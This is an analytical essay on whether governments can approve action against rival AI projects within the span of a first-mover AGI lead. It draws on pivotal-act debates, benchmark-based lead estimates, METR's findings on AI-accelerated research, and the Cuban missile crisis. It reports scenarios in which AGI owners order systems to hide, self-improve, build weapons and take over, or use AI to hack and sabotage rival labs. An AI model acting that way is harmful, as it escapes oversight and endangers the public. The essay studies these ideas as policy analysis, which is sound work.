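# Government decision speed and the length of a first-mover lead in AI

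## Why compare how fast governments decide with how long an AI lead lasts?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it. The *lead* is the time by which the most advanced developer or country is ahead of the next one. Some writers on AI risk think the length of the lead matters a great deal. They accept that the first AGI might be *aligned*, meaning that it does what its makers intend, but worry that the makers of later ones may be more careless or malicious. In their view, the leading developer must stop dangerous rival projects before they catch up.

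A company normally can't shut down other people's laboratories, least of all foreign ones. It would probably need a government's approval, and that government might need approval from a legislature or allies. If getting these approvals takes longer than the lead lasts, the plan fails, even if the AI works perfectly and everyone eventually agrees.

### The time limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a stark version of the argument in 2022. He wrote that humanity can't just decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps improving and spreading. He predicted that two years after the leading actor gains the ability to destroy the world, five other actors will have it. He argued that an agreement among all the big players to hold off would only postpone the problem, unless both hardware and software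 progress stopped worldwide.

Yudkowsky does not derive the two years or the five actors from anything, and elsewhere in the same essay he has rivals catching up after six months, a year or three years. The leader also has only until the first dangerous competitor arrives. If five arrived at even intervals over two years, the first would be there in just under five months. One can measure how long past AI leads lasted, but Yudkowsky didn't try to.

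Still, people with different politics give similar figures. The essayist Gwern, a critic of racing, grants the American side a lead of "a year (or two at the most)" over China in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in 2026 that the United States and its allies might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted against export-control evasion and the copying of American models.

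Yudkowsky thinks the leader should use the time to carry out a *pivotal act*, a single action, taken with a powerful AI, that prevents anyone else from building a catastrophic one. His stock example, which Eli Tyre quotes in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, is to burn all GPUs, the processors on which developers train and run AI. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it as a mild overestimate of how much power the real act would take. He declines to name a real one because every candidate he knows of is far outside what politicians will discuss. He also denies that any weak version exists. He argues that an AI too weak to be dangerous couldn't stop everyone else, and that if people could do so without a powerful AI, they could do it today.

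Both points affect timing. The leader can't carry out the act before it has the powerful system, so it has to do so while it still has the lead. And whoever must approve the act will be considering a proposal that nobody has prepared the public for.

### Would the leader go through with it?

Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, questions whether the owners of the first AGI would stop rival projects. Herd supposes that engineers solve the technical problem of alignment, so that the first AGI follows its owners' orders, and that capabilities then grow fairly slowly. Such an AGI couldn't release microscopic machines to melt the world's chips, so it would have to use more ordinary methods, such as breaking into rival projects' software to sabotage them and then monitoring the world to prevent new ones. That might fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the people in charge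 may not have the "chutzpah" to try.

If they don't try, AGI spreads. Each new owner can order a system to hide, improve itself and develop weapons until it is ready to take over. Herd likens this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and a single round. Everyone does better if all hold back than if all attack, but each player has a reason to strike first, and there is no later round in which the others could punish whoever did. Herd adds that the worst actor is likely to move first, because decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction.

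A commenter on the post argued that if the first attacker wins, a first attack must be enough to stop everyone else, so a pivotal act wasn't so hard. Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody, and that people who put it off for that reason may face a bloodier version later. This seems right, but it shifts the argument from what the AI can do to what its owners are willing to accept.

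Herd has given different answers on whether the first groups to control AGI would attempt a pivotal act. In a later edit to the post, Herd says they probably will, even if it is risky, because the danger is so obvious. Herd also thinks a government is more likely to act than a company, with a higher risk of nuclear escalation. These are predictions about whether a few people, whom nobody can yet identify, will have the nerve to act, and it's hard to see how anyone could be confident either way.

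### Who would have to approve

If a private company takes the lead in AI, its executives and board have to agree on what to do, but they are unlikely to make the final decision. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that the company's own government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take control by force or threaten to. A government-led project has no comparable authority above it at home.

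In the United States the president already has some of the necessary powers over companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes the Defense Production Act, under which the executive can compel firms to accept contracts that serve national defence and can control the distribution of the materials and services those contracts require. By monopolising computing power in this way, a president might in effect ban large training runs outside a government project without formally nationalising anybody. Herd, in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, thinks existing law is adequate and imagines control starting informally, with a couple of officials turning up at each laboratory and asking to follow its progress. (Herd disclaims any expertise in government or law, and took the post's list of applicable statutes from a chatbot.)

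Those powers apply only within the country. For an attack on a project abroad, the president may want the backing of Congress, which under the Constitution declares war and controls spending. If the plan relies on allied bases, or on allies cutting off a rival's supplies, those allies must also agree. Tyre leaves open whether the act would be unilateral or backed by one state or a coalition.

Whose approval a government needs depends largely on what it chooses to do. Gwern lists several things a country might do with a year of AGI supremacy. It could hack Chinese AI programmes on a massive scale, which a president might order alone. It could ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland, which would require going to the Security Council, where China has a veto. It could also license the technology to China to buy it off, or do nothing and enjoy the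 economic growth. Gwern suspects that governments will choose some easier stopgap, and cites the years after 1945, when the United States alone had the atomic bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a prompt nuclear attack on Moscow, which might have preserved the monopoly, but Gwern says it was never going to happen.

So an approver may refuse, and may be right to. Measuring how long approval takes does not show whether it should be given. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, argues that the only lasting way to win a military AI race is to disable the competitor permanently, and calls such a pre-emptive attack on a peaceful country a moral abomination.

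### The condition

Four stretches of time lie between the first warning and a finished action. *Recognition time* runs from the first sign of a threat or an advantage until decision-makers accept that it is real. *Deliberation time* is the time they spend choosing what to do. *Authorization time* runs from that choice until everyone whose approval the action requires has given it. *Execution time* runs from authorization until the action has its effect. Added together, they make the *total response time*. Write R, D, A and E for the four parts and L for the lead, and suppose that the first sign appears on the day the lead begins. Then the leader acts in time only if

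R + D + A + E < L.

Subtracting E from both sides gives R + D + A < L − E. The right-hand side is the *window*, the part of the lead during which action against rivals could begin in time to forestall them. The window is always shorter than the lead because the action itself takes time. L − E is an upper limit, since rivals who expect action can scatter or hide their computers. Approval that arrives after the window closes is too late to forestall rivals, even though the leader is still ahead.

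In a hypothetical example, the lead is 360 days and the action takes 60 days to work, so the window is 300 days.

| Days (all invented) | Early recognition, slow approval | Late recognition, one-day approval |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 30 | 280 |
| Deliberation | 30 | 30 |
| Authorization | 200 | 1 |
| Execution | 60 | 60 |
| Total response time | 320 | 371 |
| Compared with a 360-day lead | 40 days to spare | 11 days too late |

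The government in the left-hand column takes more than six months to get everyone's signature and still makes it. The one on the right gets its signatures in a day and fails, because 280 of its 300 days had gone before anyone in authority believed there was something to decide. Making approval faster only helps if approval is where the time goes. (With a lead of 180 days, which is Yudkowsky's six months, both governments fail, and the slow approver misses by 140 days.)

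A realistic worry is that governments will recognise AI's importance too late. In the Cuban missile crisis, aerial photographs showed President Kennedy what he was facing, but AI may offer no evidence that clear. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that people will probably recognise the moment when AI becomes a decisive capability only in hindsight. Herd is more hopeful, expecting evidence to accumulate as systems improve and national security staff to take it seriously sooner than elected politicians do. Herd also reports meeting people in the field who are certain that governments will step in too late to matter, and others who are equally certain that they won't.

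The inequality simplifies the real situation in a few ways. Officials can prepare an action while they are still waiting for permission, so the parts can overlap. Authorization is faster when officials seek all the approvals at once, because the total wait is then only as long as the slowest approval. The first sign may also come well before the lead begins. A government with enough warning could recognise the problem, choose a response and even approve it in advance, leaving only execution to fit inside the lead.

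The length of the lead, L, need not be fixed. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) contrasts two views of early leads in AGI: either rivals erode the lead by investing and imitating, or the leader uses its advantage to gain a larger one. Yudkowsky's deadline depends on the first view. If the second is correct, the leader may be further ahead after a year of deliberation than it was at the start, and the case for hurrying is much weaker.

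### Does it take a single act?

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), AI safety researcher Andrew Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he denies that the first developer should therefore destroy everyone else's hardware. Well before AGI, he says, a company will have other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. His sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposes many acts by many institutions instead of one, which requires more coordination but less extreme risk-taking.

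In terms of the inequality, Critch wants recognition to be finished before the lead starts. Whether that works depends on the outsiders. One commenter asked what good it does to call this the UN's job if you have no way to convince the UN to care, and added that advocates of unilateral action aren't committing a fallacy but are just more pessimistic about persuading institutions. The real disagreement seems to be about whether institutions can be persuaded, which is partly an empirical question about how quickly they respond to evidence.

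Otto Barten (2023), in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, reports that the pivotal act had by then fallen well out of favour among leading laboratories and governments, and he hopes instead for regulation that limits access to advanced AI. One commenter suggests that a civilisation already with plenty of well-behaved AI would be the first to discover any weapon that truly has no defence, and could then negotiate a treaty that AI systems enforce, or impose a ban if negotiations failed. Herd describes a collective pivotal act by a small number of AGI owners with similar values, and notes that nine nuclear powers have so far avoided catastrophe.

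More recent proposals also call for government action. *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, asks governments to intervene and halt development. In July 2026, according to a summary by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in a letter for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

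An agreement still has to be in force before the first developer who would reject it can build something dangerous, and it needs approval from more parties than a unilateral strike does. A refusal also becomes more likely as the number of developers grows. If each of 20 developers independently had a 5% chance of refusing (invented figures again), the chance of at least one refusal would be about 64%. Another of Barten's readers objects that a regime strong enough to prevent unauthorised AGI permanently would be very hard to keep democratic.

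### Might the leader act without asking?

If the leader skipped the approvals, authorization time would drop to zero. Critch thinks a team built around a pivotal act would want to use its technology quickly, before competitors could shut it down or defend themselves. He argues against building such a team because haste makes rash decisions more likely, and because word of the plan would get out and make rivals frightened and more reckless. Frightened states are more dangerous still. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* warns that governments facing permanent subordination may consider military options, including nuclear ones, before an adversary crosses the threshold. Rivals may therefore shorten the time available to a leader that plans to skip the approvals.

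Forethought's point about hard power also applies here. A company can act without permission only if its government hasn't noticed or is too slow to stop it, so the government's speed still matters, but as a check on the leader. Critch wants humanity to have a way to disable runaway AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want the AGI developers to plan it.

### Could defence do the job gradually?

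The commenter on Barten's post who proposed the AI-enforced treaty also questions whether the leader has to stop anyone. Trustworthy AI could greatly expand industry, block biological weapons with physical barriers, detection and sterilisation, and find software flaws before attackers do. A latecomer with a hostile AI would then face an opponent with far greater resources. On this view, a ban is necessary only if alignment has failed.

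Barten answered that an aligned AI does only what people let it do, and that people would find an industrial expansion on that scale frightening even if experts called it safe. Any remotely democratic plan would have to convince the public and decision-makers, which could take a long time. The reader replied that such growth could also let a country disarm its rivals safely, so if no deal proved possible, every remaining option would look "scary and abrupt".

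Tyre argues that defence is not enough, and a pre-emptive act is necessary, if some form of conflict favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side and someone can prepare for it cheaply or quietly. Nuclear weapons favour the attacker, but only about nine states have them because they are expensive and hard to hide. Tyre fears that AI will make a cheaper weapon possible, and that one such weapon is sufficient, because a defender has to be ready for every weapon an attacker might choose. One of his readers objected that by this reasoning Russia should have crushed Ukraine, since it could choose how to attack, and Tyre admits he is unsure what to make of that. He is surer that a balance favouring defence wouldn't last, because the next generation of AI, perhaps a few months later, would make new weapons possible. A government that relied on defence would then have to recognise and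 approve new measures every few months for as long as AI kept improving.

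## How long does a lead in AI last?

A lead in AI can mean the most advanced company's lead over the next company, American developers' lead over Chinese ones, or the lead of closed models over *open-weight models*. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it, while a closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or approves. Leads between companies have lately lasted weeks, while leads over Chinese developers and open-weight models have lasted several months.

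Which of these leads matters depends on whom the leader has to stop. A company that wanted to stop every other developer would have only its lead over the nearest one, which is usually another American company. The US government could hold back American companies by law, so it would have the US lead over China, which is longer. Once an open-weight model is dangerous, there is no particular rival to stop, because anyone with enough hardware can run a copy.

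### How an index turns scores into months

Developers compare models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark measures progress poorly over several years, because early models score near zero and later ones score near the maximum. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI).

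The method comes from educational testing, where statisticians call it item response theory. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that the index gives each model one number, its capability C, and each benchmark two: a difficulty d, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope a, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. In the usual form of such a model,

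expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d))).

With a slope of 0.1, for example, a model ten points above a benchmark's difficulty should score about 73%. A computer then searches for the values of C, d and a that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models can therefore be compared even if they took different tests, and nobody has to set the weight of each test by hand.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Epoch's tables put Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-5 at exactly 130 and 150. Differences between scores are meaningful, but it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because that percentage depends on where zero is set.

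Epoch AI converts the gap from points to months by calculating it for each day. It takes the best Chinese model available that day and finds the last day on which the best American model was no more than one point better. The time since then is the gap. For example, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI scores it at 151.6. The best American models scored about 150 until 17 November 2025, and on 18 November Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5. By this rule, Kimi K2.6 was 154 days, or about five months, behind on the day it came out.

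This is a *backward-looking gap*, meaning how long ago the leader had the capabilities the follower has now. It grows by a day every day and drops when the follower releases something better, so an estimate from the week of a big Chinese release will be lower than one from the week before. The *forward-looking gap* is how long the follower will need to match the leader's current capabilities. This gap matters more for government decisions, but estimating it requires a forecast.

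### Leads between companies

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it topped the index for roughly a year. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), no later model has led for nearly as long. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes at the top since February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. The median model held first place for about seven weeks.

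The time a model stays at the top resembles a forward-looking gap measured in hindsight. OpenAI's rivals, for example, took a year to reach GPT-4's level. But the seven-week figure is for individual models. A model's stay ends even when the same company replaces it with a better one, so seven weeks may understate how long a company's lead lasts.

The gaps between the leading models are small too. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported scores of 169 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 168 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 166 for both Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174. The order of the models is also uncertain. After revising its statistics, Epoch put the probability that Astra is more capable than Opus 5.5 at 72% (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch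 Brief*).

OpenAI's best score rose from 159 in April to 169 by October, which is at least 20 points a year. At that pace, a five-point lead amounts to three months of progress.

### Leads over China and over open-weight models

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. The longest gap ran from GPT-4's release until May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed it.

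Epoch AI calculated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. This gap is shorter than the gap between China and the United States, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. That is partly because Meta and other American companies have also published open-weight models, and probably also because Epoch used a generous test. It recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average gap was six months.

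The gap looks longer still when measured in points. Closed models led by an average of eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. So the same data can give a gap of four, six or more than eight months, depending on what counts as catching up.

### Why the estimates disagree

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Some people concluded that China had caught up, but scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or using software tools, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or handling very long documents. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

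The estimated lead depends as much on the choice of index as on the choice of benchmarks. Kimi K3 trailed the American frontier by 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, but by 4.4 to 5.3 months on its preliminary ECI score. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Chinese models do well, and does not adjust for each benchmark's difficulty. If each trend continues, Chinese models will overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on the ECI.

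One can also measure the gap by comparing neighbouring models or fitting a smooth line through each country's record. The smooth lines put the July gap at 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 months on the ECI. They are less sensitive to a single release, but slow to show a real change of pace.

| Comparison | Date | Backward-looking gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US over China, ECI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
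| Closed over open-weight, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) | Epoch AI |
| US over China, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| US over China, ECI | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Closed over open-weight, cybersecurity tasks only | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Mantell and Stewart |

Estimates from the autumn of 2026 tend to be higher. Dan Wang estimates in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, Hoover Institution) that American laboratories lead by six to nine months. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Wang doesn't explain his figure, but a wider gap is plausible, since the best Claude model's score rose from 160 in July to 174 in November.

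Others describe the lead as almost gone. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) cites a Stanford institute's view that China appears to be erasing it this year, and quotes a researcher who calls the gap "narrow and fragile". Part of the disagreement comes from expressing a lead as a percentage of a score, which makes nearly any lead look small. Kimi K3's preliminary ECI score was 155.5. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April, scored about 161 by scaling01's conversion from Anthropic's figures, a difference of 3.4%. Yet on the Chinese trend line, Chinese models would not reach 161 until March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview came out. On the faster trends of the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, they would reach it in late December 2026, nearly nine months after.

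These nine to eleven months are scaling01's forward-looking gap, measured from April. A government that began deliberating when Kimi K3 was released on 16 July would have had only five to eight months left. The 90% ranges are also wide, with the forecast for Z.ai alone running from late October 2026 to late April 2027.

### What public scores leave out

Outsiders can only score models they can use, and developers use their best models themselves first. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the partners got theirs. The public first got a model of similar strength, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, so dating that level of capability by the public release would put it three and a half months late. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back still stronger models in July, partly because the law on releasing them was unsettled,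 and adds that their longer safety testing may hide another month of the lead. Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models too, so only the difference between the American and Chinese delays, which nobody outside the companies knows, should be added to the gap.

Copying also makes it harder to tell how long a lead lasts. In *distillation*, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, or uses the stronger one to grade its own model's answers. Anthropic has repeatedly traced attempts to do this to Chinese laboratories. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, despite having less computing power. Distillation is one possible explanation. Others are that catching up is easier than leading, and that scaling01 looked only at the fastest-growing Chinese companies.

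A follower that depends on distillation can keep close behind the leader's released models but can't copy a model it has no access to. If the leader stopped releasing models, or got better at detecting copyists, the forward-looking gap would lengthen, although the backward-looking gap on that day would be the same as before. This is one reason to expect the measured gaps to understate how long China would need on its own. (Another, which Epoch AI mentions, is that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, probably because their developers optimise harder for the public ones.)

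Theft can shorten a lead. Someone who steals the trained parameters, or *weights*, of the leader's best model has that model immediately, however many months behind they were on the index the day before. Marsh writes in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that data centres able to resist a hostile state would massively reduce this risk. The thief would still need chips to run the model. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, so the United States could run about seven times as many copies as China. That would still be a large advantage in tasks that thousands of copies can share, such as searching for software vulnerabilities.

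A general index may also measure the wrong lead, because disabling a rival's computers takes hacking skill, and the gap in hacking can differ from the average. A model that is behind can still be dangerous. Mantell and Stewart place Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, yet in a controlled test by Epoch it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

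The leader may also be unable to use its whole lead. If Yudkowsky is right that no harmless AI could carry out a pivotal act, the leader's AI may become dangerous before it is capable of the act, and the time between the two shortens the usable lead. Suppose that the leader is six months ahead, that both sides improve by 20 points a year, and that the act requires five points more than the level at which a rival's AI would be dangerous. The leader needs three months to gain those five points, which leaves three months before the first rival reaches the dangerous level. If the gap is ten points, the leader has no time left.

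Some plans need a longer lead than nine months, the highest of the recent estimates. Marsh describes one such plan, though he prefers an agreement with China. The US government would build a lead of at least a year, work with willing AGI projects, sabotage the others and use the lead for automated alignment research.

### When AI speeds up AI research

AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

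Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to more of it over the next year.

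METR (2026) had made a rougher calculation in July, based on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so the gain in research must be smaller. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, a standard economic formula (Cobb–Douglas) multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Every formula METR tried gave more than a doubling. All of them assume that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before 2025, which is questionable when AI writes it. Progress also need not speed up as much as output per researcher, because experiments still take computing power and time.

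Whether such a speed-up lengthens the lead depends on when the follower gets it too. In a hypothetical example, the leader stands at 150 index points and the follower is six months behind. Both improve by 15 points a year, so the gap is 7.5 points. The leader's pace then doubles to 30 points a year. The table shows where both sides stand twelve months later.

| When the follower's pace doubles | Leader | Follower | Difference in points | Backward-looking gap | Forward-looking gap |
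|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When its own AI reaches 150, six months later | 180 | 165 | 15 | 6 months | 6 months |
| On the same day as the leader's | 180 | 172.5 | 7.5 | 3 months | 3 months |
| Never | 180 | 157.5 | 22.5 | 9 months | 18 months |

If the leader is six months ahead and each side's progress doubles in speed once its own AI is good enough to help, the follower still reaches each level of capability six months after the leader. But once both sides have sped up, six months brings twice as much progress as before, so the leader's advantage in capability has doubled. That could make decisive action more feasible without giving anyone more time to approve it.

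If both sides speed up on the same day, perhaps because both can rent the same coding agents, the difference in capability stays the same and the follower covers it in half the time. A follower that never speeds up falls further behind every month. The backward-looking gap is then nine months, but the follower needs 18 months to reach the leader's present level.

The lead will tend to lengthen if the leader keeps its best research AI to itself, or if progress depends on experiments that need a lot of computing power. It will tend to shrink if the leader sells its research tools, loses its weights, or runs into hard problems whose solutions the follower can copy. It also shrinks if the leader slows down to work on safety, which is how Marsh's plan would use the lead.

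METR's report contains one hint about which of these is happening. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic may be pulling away, but METR says that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Other developers have sped up too. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Because China is short of chips, the American lead over China is more likely to grow than one American company's lead over another. Wang says the gap in computing power is still widening.

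Secrecy protects a lead but also makes it harder for a government to recognise. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Even people with access to the evidence can disagree about what has happened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review in November, nearly four months later.

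### A century in a decade

Some people expect much more than a doubling at one company. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. They estimate that the work developers get from the same computing power grows about tenfold a year, and that the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together these increase AI research labour 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. Once AI does as much research as people, the total grows at nearly the AI's rate.

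To convey what this would be like, they imagine everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 taking place in the decade after 1925, so that every interval shrinks to a tenth. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis, which took 13 days, is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.

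MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that faster technological progress would change the course of history, because human brains would not speed up with it and many institutions would keep to their fixed schedules. If everything ran ten times as fast, including people's thoughts and meetings, history would take the same course in less time. They compare a tenfold speedup in technology alone to technology advancing at its historical rate while everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. They think AI advisers might help, but people would still have to understand the advice and agree on it. They also expect progress to be uneven, with mathematics and computer science moving faster than drug development, which has to wait for slow experiments. They don't claim that faster progress would be worse overall.

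A tenfold speed-up would change a lead far more than METR's doubling. If both sides got it on the same day, a six-month lead would shrink to 18 days. If the follower got it six months after the leader, the lead would still be six months long, but in those six months the leader would make five years' worth of progress at the old pace. A 200-day approval, like the one in the earlier hypothetical government, would span about five and a half years' worth of progress at that pace. By the time officials approved an action, the rival or technology it was meant for could easily have changed.

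Robert Kennedy, who took part in his brother's deliberations during the Cuban missile crisis, wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different and far riskier course.

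## How fast can a government decide in an acute crisis?

Robert Kennedy's remark can be checked, because his brother secretly taped many of the meetings and aides took notes at others. President John F. Kennedy learned of Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba on the morning of 16 October 1962. Eight days later the US Navy was blockading the island, and four days after that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Few governments have moved faster on anything so dangerous, but the missiles had been arriving for about six weeks before Kennedy knew of them.

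### Before the photographs

Khrushchev decided in May or June 1962 to send missiles to Cuba, and the first ones arrived in early September, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution (2012). US intelligence had seen an unusual Soviet arms build-up there since mid-July, and by early September about 70 ships had delivered weapons and construction equipment. On 19 September the intelligence agencies nevertheless advised, in their fourth reassuring estimate of the year, that a Soviet missile base in Cuba would be incompatible with Soviet policy as they understood it.

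Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA office responsible for the estimate, argued in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that his analysts had weighed the evidence fairly. Agents and refugees had sent in thousands of reports, most of them wrong. The CIA's inspector general later picked out eight that did point to the missiles. Kent thought only two or three of these should have raised the alarm, and none of those had come in by 19 September. The rest could have supported almost any theory, so the analysts relied on the Soviet leaders' record of caution.

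The CIA's director, John McCone, disagreed with his own analysts. He couldn't see why the Soviets would put so many anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba unless something more was coming. He was right, but he had no direct evidence. Senator Kenneth Keating told the Senate on 10 October that work had begun on at least half a dozen missile sites. Six days later, Kennedy's advisers still didn't know where Keating had got his information.

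Flying over the island would have settled the matter. According to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962), a CIA official told Kennedy that no U-2 spy plane had photographed Cuba between 29 August and 14 October, partly because of bad weather and partly to avoid provoking the new anti-aircraft batteries. (Kent mentions aerial photographs from September, so the official may have meant only the part of the island where the missiles were.)

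A U-2 photographed the sites on 14 October, and analysts identified the missiles the next day. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told the president at 8:45 a.m. on the 16th. Recognition took two days from the photographs, about four weeks from the first good reports by observers, six weeks from the first missiles' arrival, or three months from the start of the build-up. The two-day figure is much too short, because recognition time starts with the first sign of a threat.

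The president's advisers could accept the threat within a day because specialists already knew what a Soviet medium-range missile looked like. Robert Kennedy (1969) writes in *Thirteen Days*, his memoir of the Cuban missile crisis, that all he saw in the photographs was what looked like a field cleared for a farm, and that he later heard nearly everyone else had thought the same. That evening Bundy pressed the CIA's deputy director on how anyone knew what the objects were, and was told that they matched missiles analysts had already verified in the Soviet Union. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had spent part of the day trying to prove that they weren't medium-range missiles, and had failed.

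### From air strike to blockade

Kennedy and his advisers first met at 11:50 a.m. on Tuesday the 16th, for just over an hour. In the transcript at the JFK Library, Secretary of State Dean Rusk describes two broad options. The United States could bomb the sites without warning, or it could alert its allies and warn Khrushchev, giving him a chance to back down. McNamara wanted everyone to accept that any air strike had to come before the missiles were operational, because after that nobody could promise to destroy them before the Soviets launched some.

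Kennedy leaned towards bombing. "We're certainly going to do number one," he said near the end, meaning an air strike on the missiles alone. He left open only whether to bomb Cuba's airfields as well or to invade. Bundy had to ask whether Kennedy had ruled out a political approach, and someone, probably General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, promised to prepare for both a political and a military approach.

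They met again that evening, and Naftali and Zelikow published the transcript as *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. McNamara reported that the air force could strike on Saturday at the earliest, if Kennedy decided on Friday. The Joint Chiefs, who head the armed services, opposed hitting only the missiles. They wanted a surprise attack on Cuba's aircraft and air defences too, with perhaps 700 to 1,000 flights a day for five days. McNamara also described a middle course, in which the navy would stop more offensive weapons from reaching Cuba while aircraft watched the ones already there, though he thought it had major defects. He complained that nobody had properly considered the consequences of any of these actions, and wanted the State and Defense departments to write down the likely ones that night.

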